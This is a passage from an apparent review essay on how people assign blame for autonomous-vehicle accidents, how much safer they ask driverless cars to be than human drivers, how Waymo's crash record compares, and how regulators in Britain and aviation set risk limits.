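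Most real victims would have someone other than the machine to blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. When a system's explanation revealed that it had discriminated by race or gender, people blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the system more. Across the studies, unfairness mainly increased blame for developers, and harmfulness mainly increased blame for users. Blame for the system depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine, and those who did blamed it as much as the humans.

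This fits the idea that a company can betray people but its machine can't. Discrimination breaches a duty, and participants held it against the people who could have had that duty. But people don't always assign blame according to who had control. In the seven experiments of *Not in Control, but Liable?*, with 2,668 participants, people held the occupant of a driverless car more responsible for a pedestrian's injury than they held a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although neither was driving.

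### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Who was in control | Who made a mistake | Whom people judged | Whom they judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | human and machine | both | the driver, and the car or its maker | human |
| Awad and colleagues | human and machine | one of them | the driver, and the car or its maker | neither |
| Liu and Du | human and machine | one of them | the driver, or the system with its maker | machine |
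| Zhang and colleagues | human or machine | the one in control | the human or the system | usually the machine |
| Hidalgo and others | human or machine | neither | the human or the machine | machine |
| Lima and colleagues (2021) | human or machine | the one that did the harm | the human or the machine | human |

These differences explain much of the conflict. When a human and a machine both make mistakes in the same car, people readily blame the human and so blame the machine less. When the machine drives alone, there is nobody else in the car to blame.

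The row for Liu and Du is harder to reconcile with the row above it, since both involve shared control and a single mistake. The results may differ because participants in Awad's studies rated both drivers in the same story, which could have encouraged them to be even-handed, whereas Liu and Du's participants read about only one kind of crash. Including the manufacturer in the question probably mattered too. Lima's participants, who could punish the machine separately from its manufacturer and others, were more lenient toward the machine than toward a human. A finding that people blame "the machine" more could therefore mean that they blame the company behind it.

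### An experiment with sitting judges

Most of these participants will never decide a case, but *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) studied 967 American and Canadian judges, nearly all of them trial judges, who were attending professional training. The researchers believe that over 90% of the judges in the room took part.

All the judges read about a fictional taxi company with both self-driving and human-driven cars. They also read that "extensive research and experience" had found similar accident rates for the two. In the story, sunlight flashing off a mirrored building made the road look clear, and a taxi hit a pedestrian. The two versions of the story differed in substance only in whether the flash fooled the car's sensors or the driver's eyes.

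For 531 of the judges, the pedestrian was a woman who was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. They divided responsibility between her and the company, on average assigning the company 52% when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a human drove. Under the law in these judges' states, a pedestrian who bears more than half the responsibility receives nothing. She would have received some money under the split chosen by 67% of the judges in the self-driving version and 51% in the human-driven version.

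Some versions named the human driver. The company's share was 39% when Brad was driving, 43% with DeShawn and 47% with Bonnie. Bonnie's taxi did not differ significantly from the self-driving one, and significantly more judges put at least half the fault on her taxi than on Brad's. Judges reacted to the machine, but may have reacted nearly as much to a woman's name.

The other 436 judges read about a man who was hit on a pedestrian crossing and still had headaches and a stiff neck two years later. The company had accepted full liability, and the parties had settled his medical costs and lost earnings. The judges only had to decide how much he should get for pain and suffering.

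| Award | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 6% | 13% |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 13% | 9% |

The mean was 29% higher for the self-driving taxi, and the difference was significant in a statistical model that allowed for the very uneven awards. But the identical medians suggest that the typical judge treated the two men much the same, and that the difference came from judges at the extremes. About 22% of the judges gave no figure, and many of them noted that they had too little information. Politics also seemed to matter. Among judges who identified as Republicans, the means were $365,000 and $172,000, while Democrats made almost no distinction. Only 86 judges identified as Republicans, so that contrast is rough.

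The result on fault is easier to defend than the one on damages. A judge could reasonably expect more of a machine, or think that a team of engineers with years to prepare has less excuse than a driver with a second to react. She might also question whether a car with radar needed to see the pedestrian. But compensation should depend on the injury, which was the same in both cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined that the self-driving car hit harder, since human drivers often brake at the last moment. Others may have thought the company more culpable and used compensation to punish it.

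### Betrayal aversion as one of six biases

Rachlinski and Wistrich list six biases, including betrayal aversion, that could make a driverless car's accident seem worse. They did not try to separate these biases in their experiment, but its details make some more plausible than others.

| Bias | Why the accident might seem worse | How well it fits the judges' case |
|---|---|---|
| Normality bias | unfamiliar causes of harm attract more blame | well, since the company was the first to use such taxis |
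| Naturalness bias | people prefer natural things, and a human driver seems more natural | fairly well |
| Betrayal aversion | the car was supposed to be safer | poorly, since nobody had promised this |
| Availability heuristic | news coverage makes such crashes easy to recall | fairly well, though judges had read that accident rates were similar |
| Algorithm aversion | people forgive human errors more readily | well |
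| Anti-corporate bias | people are harsher on companies than on individuals | poorly, since the same company was the defendant in both versions |

Some judges may still have expected a self-driving taxi to be safer, regardless of what they read about accident rates. But the victims were pedestrians, who had not trusted the taxi as a passenger does.

An experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, cited by Rachlinski and Wistrich, provides better evidence that betrayal affects punishment. Students awarded punitive damages (money added to compensation as punishment) more often and in larger amounts when a defective fire alarm had started a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. Both products are artificial, familiar and made by companies, so most of the other five biases can't easily explain the difference. But the students may have thought that a company must be more careless to make a fire alarm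 that starts fires. Still, a similar comparison would have helped with the judges, half of whom could have read that the company advertised its self-driving taxis as the safest on the road.

### What juries might do

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predict that juries will award punitive damages against makers of driverless cars more often, and in larger amounts, than they have against carmakers in the past. They base this partly on betrayal aversion. A company has to tell the public that its cars are safer than human drivers, because safety is the main reason to accept them. After a crash, that claim can make jurors feel that the company broke its word. Marchant and Bazzi call this a catch-22 and advise companies to say plainly that their cars will sometimes make mistakes.

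They expect other habits of thought to increase the damages. Jurors dread unfamiliar technology, and in hindsight an accident looks easier to foresee than it was. Jurors also dislike companies that weigh the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. In experiments, mock jurors awarded higher punitive damages against companies that had done such an analysis than against companies that had not. The damages were higher still if the company had put a higher value on a human life, even though a higher value gives safety more weight in the analysis.

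Several things could make juries more lenient. Good evidence that the cars reduce deaths overall should help, and so should compliance with a respected safety standard. A company can also update its whole fleet after one accident, which makes it harder to accuse the company of ignoring a known fault.

Marchant and Bazzi also expect companies to benefit from jurors' tendency to count accidents without considering how much driving produced them. In one experiment, people judged two chemical companies equally reckless although one had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000. But this tendency could just as easily hurt a company with a very large fleet, which will have many accidents even at a low rate. That company will be the defendant in most of the lawsuits, whereas human drivers' accidents are spread over millions of defendants.

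The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect and relies heavily on mock-jury research about other products. The judges' awards are consistent with it, but Rachlinski and Wistrich did not ask about punitive damages. Real jurors also hear weeks of evidence and argue with one another before they decide. The betrayal part of the prediction is the least certain, because no experiment described here varied whether the maker of a driverless car had promised safety.

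### The missing comparison with nature

Almost all of this research compares a machine with a human, whereas a test of betrayal aversion needs a comparison with chance.

Some studies have compared simpler artificial hazards with natural ones. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which people thought that sulphur dioxide had done more serious harm when it came from a factory than when it came from a volcano, although it killed fifteen people in both cases. In another, people said they would rather suffer an electrical burn from lightning than from a fallen power line. But neither a factory nor a power line chooses its actions, and participants in the power-line study also thought the artificial hazards were more dangerous, so they did not treat the risks as equal. Hidalgo's experiments included a falling tree, but it fell in both the human and machine versions of the scenario, so they did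 not compare a machine with nature.

An experiment to fill the gap would need a measure that also works when there is nobody to punish, such as compensation from a public fund that charges no one. Participants would read about a passenger who breaks an arm on a taxi ride and decide how much the fund should pay. Depending on the version, the injury would result from a falling branch, a human driver's mistake or a driverless taxi's mistake. Every version would state the same one in ten million chance of such an injury.

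The design should also vary trust separately from the cause of the accident. In half the versions, an organisation would have inspected the trees, trained the driver or tested the car, and told passengers that they could rely on it. In the other half, nobody would have told passengers anything. Participants would learn that the organisation had done its work honestly and well, so its assurance would not affect the odds of an accident or whether anyone had been negligent.

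| Bias | Where compensation should be higher |
|---|---|
| Betrayal aversion | after an assurance, whatever the cause |
| Naturalness bias | after either driver's mistake, compared with the branch |
| Algorithm aversion | after the driverless taxi's mistake, compared with the human's |

The design would separate all three even if they were present at once. Questions about blame and punishment would follow, with separate answers for the car, the driver and the organisation.

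The study would need about 215 people for each of the six versions, or roughly 1,300 in total. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an assurance, if that effect were as modest as the effect on blame of switching from human to automation in Liu and Du's experiment. Testing whether an assurance matters more for a driverless taxi than for a tree would take about twice as many people. A separate group could read the same six descriptions before any accident and say which trips they would take. Their answers would show whether people who set compensation and people who avoid a risk are reacting to the same thing.

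## How safe the public asks autonomous systems to be

In surveys, people set much stricter limits on the risk they would accept from self-driving cars than the results of trust games would lead us to expect.

### Reading a limit from a survey

Risk researchers have two main ways to find out what risks people accept. In the revealed-preference method, they look at the risks people already live with and assume that society has sensibly balanced those risks against their benefits. By that logic, a self-driving car that is as useful as an ordinary car becomes acceptable once it is as safe. In the expressed-preference method, researchers ask people directly. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020) used this second method in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* because almost nobody they surveyed could have ridden in a self-driving car.

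Interviewers in South Korea and China asked people in parks, bus stations and shopping malls to fill in a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. The questionnaire listed possible death rates, from one death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million. For each rate, people chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Similar lists covered injuries and property damage.

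Liu and colleagues counted the last two answers as acceptance and plotted the share of people who accepted each death rate against the logarithm of the rate. The points lay close to a straight line, so the researchers could estimate the rate that any given share of people would accept. Half of the South Koreans accepted about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only about 1 per 455,000 from self-driving cars. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a tolerance ratio of about 4.5. The researchers calculated this ratio for acceptance shares from 30% to 80% and averaged the results.

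| Harm | Tolerance ratio, human driver to self-driving car, South Korea | The same ratio, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The researchers summarize the ratios for deaths by saying that people require self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. The Chinese answers came from 499 people in the group's own earlier survey, so only the answers from the 549 South Koreans test this estimate with new data. Neither sample was nationally representative.

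The "four to five times" figure comes from comparing two groups, each of which considered only one kind of car. No respondent stated the multiple, so none had a chance to exaggerate the contrast for the interviewer's benefit. However, the self-driving group also read that such cars would handle daily transport in the future. Some of them may expect future roads to be safer whoever is driving, which would raise the ratio even if they had no objection to machine drivers.

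The limits are hard to take literally. South Korea's actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half the sample would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times, yet people in both countries kept driving. The ratio between the limits for autonomous and human-driven cars is more believable, because it stays the same if people overstate their strictness about both in the same proportion.

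Liu and colleagues also checked the ratio with a different question. They asked 120 young South Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. The group rated the acceptability of a trip's risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 an earlier group gave for a trip with an average human taxi driver. This result fits the ratio but only weakly supports it. The comparison had a margin of error of about half a point, nearly as large as the 0.56-point gap in acceptability between a human driver and an equally safe self-driving taxi. The researchers tested no other multiple, so a taxi twice as safe might have scored just as well.

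### Asking for a minimum

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies asking a total of 4,566 Americans to name the least safe car or driver they would ride with. This cut-off is similar to the minimum acceptable probability (MAP) that players name in the trust game. But trust-game players could lose money by misstating their MAP, while survey respondents had no money at stake if they gave a strict answer.

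In the first study, 1,745 people used a slider to show what share of the average driver's crashes a self-driving car or human driver would have to avoid before they would take a ride-sharing trip. Being four times as safe as the average driver means avoiding 75% of crashes, and being five times as safe means avoiding 80%. When a self-driving car avoided 10% of crashes, 11% of participants would ride in it. At 75% and 90%, people were significantly more willing to ride with a human than in an equally safe self-driving car.

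The second study (896 people) and the third (1,925 people) used percentiles instead. In the third, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

Percentiles cannot be converted into a tolerance ratio without knowing how much crash risk varies between drivers. They do suggest that much of the strictness has nothing to do with machines. The middle driver is at the 50th percentile, so people wanted 18 points more than that from a human stranger, and another 11 from a car. (The questions were also a little muddled. In the second study, the example described safety as a lower lifetime risk of dying, but the slider asked for a percentile.)

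In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the safety record of human drivers. The survey answers are less demanding than that, since a car safer than 79% of drivers would still crash. In the second study, a few people (19) said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked with the very worst drivers, and only one person said this of a human driver.

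### What betrayal aversion could explain

Neither group measured betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues suspect, as Marchant and Bazzi do, that promises of safety make a fatal crash feel like a betrayal, but they did not test this. The trust games give a rough estimate of how much betrayal aversion could add to the level of safety people ask for. That estimate needs adjusting because the games compared a person with chance, while the surveys compared a machine with a human driver.

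In the trust-game formula, the chance of harm that a person tolerates is proportional to 1 / (1 + b), where b is the betrayal cost. The tolerance ratio for a human driver relative to a self-driving car is therefore

(1 + b for the car) / (1 + b for the driver)

| Betrayal cost, human driver | Betrayal cost, self-driving car | Tolerance ratio, human driver to self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
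| 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 4.7 |

Betrayal aversion explains none of the gap if a passenger would feel as betrayed by a careless taxi driver as by a careless car company. It explains the most if the whole of the original American effect applies to the car and none of it to the human driver. It would then account for a ratio of 1.5, leaving a factor of about three unexplained even in China, where the ratio for deaths was lower. The later trust games suggest a ratio of 1.2 or less, which would leave a factor of about four unexplained.

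Betrayal could explain everything only if being betrayed were at least 3.7 times as bad as going from the best outcome to the worst. This is possible when the worst outcome is losing a few dollars, but hard to make sense of when it is death.

The airbag experiment has the opposite problem, because its ratio was above 100. If people treated every death in a self-driving car like a death caused by an airbag, they would want the car to be 100 times as safe. A ratio of 4.7 would require only one death in 27 to count as that kind of betrayal. A supporter of betrayal aversion can therefore match the survey result by choosing which deaths count, so the result does not test the theory.

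### Other reasons for the demand

Distrust of the car's driving is one cause with direct evidence. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students and 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi ride. Half imagined a human driver of average safety, and half imagined a self-driving car that was exactly as safe.

| Average rating out of 10 | China, human driver | China, self-driving | South Korea, human driver | South Korea, self-driving |
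|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 |

The researchers then estimated that differences in trust went along with about two-thirds of the gap in acceptability in China and two-fifths in South Korea. Fear and dread differed far more between the two taxis than trust did, but they did not reliably explain the gap in acceptability. In South Korea, however, they explained about three times as much as trust did of the gap in participants' stated willingness to take the ride.

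The researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so these figures don't prove that low trust made the risk less acceptable. People who disliked the idea of self-driving cars might have given low ratings for both trust and acceptability. The trust question was also about driving performance, so a low rating may reflect doubt that the car is as safe as described in the questionnaire, rather than fear of betrayal.

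People's opinion of their own driving is another possible cause. In the first American study, the median person thought that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove the way she did. This could be true if a small number of bad drivers cause most crashes. In the second study, half the sample ranked themselves at or above the 76th percentile, which is harder to justify. People who rated themselves higher also demanded safer cars, which makes sense because someone who believes she is in the top quarter would expect an average driver to be less safe than she is. The two answers might also be related because both sliders ran from 0 to 100 and some people tend to choose high numbers.

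Shariff and colleagues tested this cause in their third study by telling half the participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. Participants' ratings of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Overconfidence seems to raise the level of safety people demand from human drivers, with little sign that it does the same for self-driving cars.

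The researchers attribute the 11-point gap between the car and the human to algorithm aversion. The second study suggests that this aversion is stronger among people who did not place themselves in the top 10% of drivers. Their odds of accepting a ride at the 90th percentile were about five times as high with a human as with a car, while people who did place themselves in the top 10% distinguished much less between the two. But "algorithm aversion" is mostly a label for the gap rather than an explanation, since disbelief, fear or betrayal aversion could each produce it.

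Loss of control cannot fully explain the gap, because the gap remained for taxis, and a passenger controls neither kind of taxi. It may have contributed to the ratio of four to five, since people reading about ordinary cars could imagine themselves driving.

Finally, the surveys let respondents ask for a safer car without having to pay a higher fare or wait longer for it. A survey that offered a choice between a cheaper ride now and a safer ride in five years would probably produce a lower multiple, though respondents might still hold machines to a stricter standard than humans.

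### Whether the cars already meet the demand

Survey respondents were asked about hypothetical cars, but real driverless cars now have a safety record. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had covered by the end of June 2026. Its cars had three, which is so few that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%, which makes the cars 5.6 times as safe by that measure.

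The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Companies have to report far more trivial incidents than human drivers do. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and kept only the roughly one-fifth that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

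These results can be set beside what the South Koreans and the Chinese asked for.

| Harm | How many times as safe people wanted the cars to be | Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 2.7 | no comparable figure |
| Injury | 2.4 to 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Death | 4.7 to 5.5 | too few miles | too few miles |

The cars already exceed what people in either country asked for on injuries, but they fall a little short on minor damage. Nobody knows whether they meet the demand on deaths. The comparison is rough, because people in Seoul were not thinking of taxis in Phoenix. Still, the demand for cars four or five times as safe, which sounded extreme in 2020, is close to what one company now reports.

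### Which human driver to compare with

Both comparisons found about 80% fewer injury crashes, but from very different rates. Waymo reports 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own vehicles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS report 1.49 and 0.28. Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury, and it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Teoh and colleagues do not adjust the human count, and instead exclude the Waymo incidents that a person would probably not have reported. The agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than either result alone.

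The two analyses agree much less about San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer, with only 35% fewer crashes overall. In Phoenix, Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for all of the difference between the two human baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS baseline of 1.27. Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because busy streets produce more crashes, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

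The 35% figure probably understates the cars' advantage. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police, and the data support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. The true proportions are unlikely to differ that much, so the police in San Francisco probably record a smaller share of minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

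A different objection is that the average driver is a poor standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues reply that it is legitimate to compare cars either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road, but it cannot turn this into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Survey respondents who are sober and attentive when they drive are safer than the average driver, so it is not irrational for them to want a car that is also safer than the average driver.

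Empty cars also make the safety record look better, since they have fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of the 33 crashes with people aboard, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If the cars carried passengers for half of their miles, they would have had 0.6 such crashes per million occupied miles, compared with 1.7 for human drivers. That reduction of about 65% would make the cars nearly three times as safe, rather than five times. Empty cars don't explain the whole reduction, though, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

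Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble lately. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. The record also covers only one company, and no other operator publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the president of IIHS says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

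### Too few deaths to count

The surveys found that people's safety demands were strictest for deaths, the hardest outcome to measure. Waymo has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or only about one per 50 million.

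To show with 95% confidence that its cars are 4.7 times as safe as human drivers on this measure, Waymo would need to drive about 640 million miles without a fatal crash. That is more than twice the distance it had driven by June 2026. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about a billion miles, even if another driver had caused it. Until then, anyone who wants evidence about deaths has to rely on the record for serious injuries and assume that a car that avoids serious injuries also avoids deaths. That assumption is reasonable for city streets but less so for freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

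### Who rides

Riding in driverless cars is a better test of acceptance than moving a slider in a survey, and many people now ride in them. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company's public service had reached 14 cities by September. Popa reports that in November, even with its freeway service shut down, Waymo was still providing more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets.

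California publishes more detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth has been uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed freeway driving from the end of July.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless rides per week in California |
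|---|---|
| April, best week | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

Longer trips without freeways are a simpler explanation for the summer dip than riders losing their nerve. The record in September suggests the incidents did not put riders off for long. But the company was also adding cars, so new customers may have replaced some who left.

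Robotaxi ridership doesn't show that people were insincere in the surveys, because riders are getting roughly the level of safety that respondents demanded. A passenger who insists on a car five times as safe as a human driver can take a Waymo without contradicting that demand, at least as far as injuries are concerned. There would be reason to doubt the survey answers if many people chose a driverless taxi that was only 10% safer than a human driver.

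Ridership figures also leave out people who refuse to ride. Half a million weekly trips could come from a few hundred thousand enthusiasts, and the surveys found some people who would ride however unsafe the vehicle was. Riders may be thinking about the fare or the quiet, and few will have looked up the crash rate. The figures don't measure the tolerance of pedestrians and other drivers, who share the risk without riding.

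### Opinion after a crash

Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the two polls, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a fatal crash involved Tesla's driving software. In a 2017 Pew poll, 42% of those unwilling to ride gave lack of trust as a reason, 30% gave safety, and 9% said they enjoyed driving.

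A rise of ten points in six months is large, and the crashes are the obvious cause, but two polls cannot rule out other causes or show why the crashes mattered. People might have felt betrayed because they thought the companies had broken a promise, but they might instead have become more afraid because they now thought the cars were more dangerous or because the crashes were on the news every night.

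The people polled had almost no experience of the cars, since Waymo did not open its driverless service in Phoenix until 2020. The polls are therefore a poor guide to opinion in 2026, but they help in interpreting the survey evidence. Shariff and colleagues ran their third study on 22 May 2018, a few weeks after the second poll, so their respondents wanted a car safer than 79% of drivers at a time when the public was unusually nervous.

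In 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and Uber's earlier one were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Regulators and investors also influence decisions to close a programme, so the closures do not measure how much risk the public will accept.

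### Medical AI and AI agents

The multiple of four to five is for cars and should not be applied to other AI systems. Even for cars, it ranged from 2.4 for injuries in China to 5.5 for deaths in South Korea. The broader finding that people want machines to be safer than humans is more likely to hold for other systems. Shariff and colleagues note that earlier research found algorithm aversion in medical diagnosis, so patients may well want an AI to make fewer mistakes than a doctor before they accept it as readily.

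The causes will differ between systems, though. Most adults drive and have an opinion of their own skill, but hardly anyone reads their own X-rays, so overconfidence should matter little in medicine. It could matter more for an AI agent that books flights or answers emails, because its users do those jobs themselves. Fear may also matter less in medicine than in cars, because a computer reading a scan is not frightening in the way that sitting in a car with an empty driver's seat is, even if the computer's reading is more dangerous.

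The method used in South Korea and China would suit medical AI quite well. Researchers could list rates of missed tumours, from one in 100 scans to one in 100,000, tell half the participants that a radiologist reads the scans and the other half that an AI does, and compare the rates each group accepts. They would also have to describe the tumours, since missing a slow-growing one does less harm.

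General-purpose AI is much harder to fit into such a list. A chatbot can give a bad recipe or bad advice about a drug overdose, and no single human error rate applies to both. An agent with access to a company's files might delete one document or all of them. The car surveys described one victim at a time, whereas a fault in a widely used AI system could harm thousands of people at the same time. Someone who accepts one death a year per million people from separate accidents may refuse a yearly one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies at once, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

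## The risk limits that regulators and developers set

Regulators need a risk limit that companies can meet and officials can check, a constraint that survey respondents don't face. Regulators have four main ways to set a limit, and most rules combine them.

An absolute limit is a fixed maximum risk, such as one death in ten million hours of use. It works even for a machine with no human equivalent, such as a nuclear reactor, but somebody has to justify the number and find a way to measure the risk.

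A comparative limit judges a new system's risk against that of systems people already use. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two versions. Under "positive risk balance", a driverless vehicle must cause fewer deaths and injuries than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems. Comparative limits let officials avoid saying how many deaths are acceptable. However, an overall comparison can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, since a fleet that saved 50 drivers a year and killed 10 more cyclists would pass.

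Regulators can also tell companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This limit tightens by itself as safety measures become cheaper.

The last option is to require a process without setting a numerical risk limit. The company has to look for hazards, test for them, monitor the system in use and explain why it considers the system safe. This is often the only option when nobody can measure the risk, but two companies can follow the same process and end up with very different risks.

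### Britain's tolerability figures

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines absolute limits with a requirement to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, describes three regions of risk that HSE first set out for nuclear power stations. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the company has made them ALARP.

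Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives the figures that hazardous industries now generally use.

| Yearly risk of death | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE set even this absolute limit by comparison with existing risks, choosing 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups of workers already faced.

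The middle region is so wide that most cases depend on ALARP. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 200 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death a year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 200 × 0.000025 × 20 = 0.1 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. The company can refuse to buy the valve only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. It would have to buy the valve at £300,000 but probably not at £5 million. HSE has never set an exact threshold for gross disproportion.

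HSE did not write these limits for roads, where the risk of death is far above the "broadly acceptable" level. The average American's risk of dying in a traffic crash was about 1 in 9,300 in 2025, slightly above HSE's maximum for the public. *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026), published by the non-profit European Transport Safety Council, gives the EU figure as 43 deaths per million inhabitants, or about 1 in 23,000. A regulator who held driverless cars to the "broadly acceptable" level would be requiring a roughly fortyfold improvement on European roads.

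Companies can also misuse the figures, a practice that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One way is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for a person's total risk. A site with 20 hazards could then expose its neighbours to almost 20 times the maximum risk, even though each hazard was within the limit.

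Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people die at once. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* therefore adds a criterion for large accidents. An accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

### One in a billion flight hours

American and European aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard.

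Aviation regulators based their limit for each catastrophic failure on the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that all the systems of a new aircraft together should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which they admitted was a guess, and divided the allowance equally among them. This limited each failure to one in a billion flight hours.

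Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the systems fail independently, so regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

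The limit also works only if someone recognizes that a failure would be catastrophic. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after software activated when it should not have. Boeing had put this failure in a less severe category because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.

Even in aviation, engineers can't calculate a failure rate for software as they would for a pump, because software doesn't wear out and copies of the same program share the same mistakes. Regulators instead accept evidence of a strict development process. They therefore already use the fourth kind of limit for the part of an aircraft that most resembles a driverless car's decision-making.

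### Rules for driverless vehicles

**Great Britain.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. In June 2026 the government published a draft in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). It chose the lowest standard the Act allows, equivalence to careful and competent drivers, and argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

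This is still stricter than matching the average driver, because any comparison with human drivers would have to use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Another of the ten draft principles is that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group, which could rule out the fleet that saves drivers but puts cyclists in more danger.

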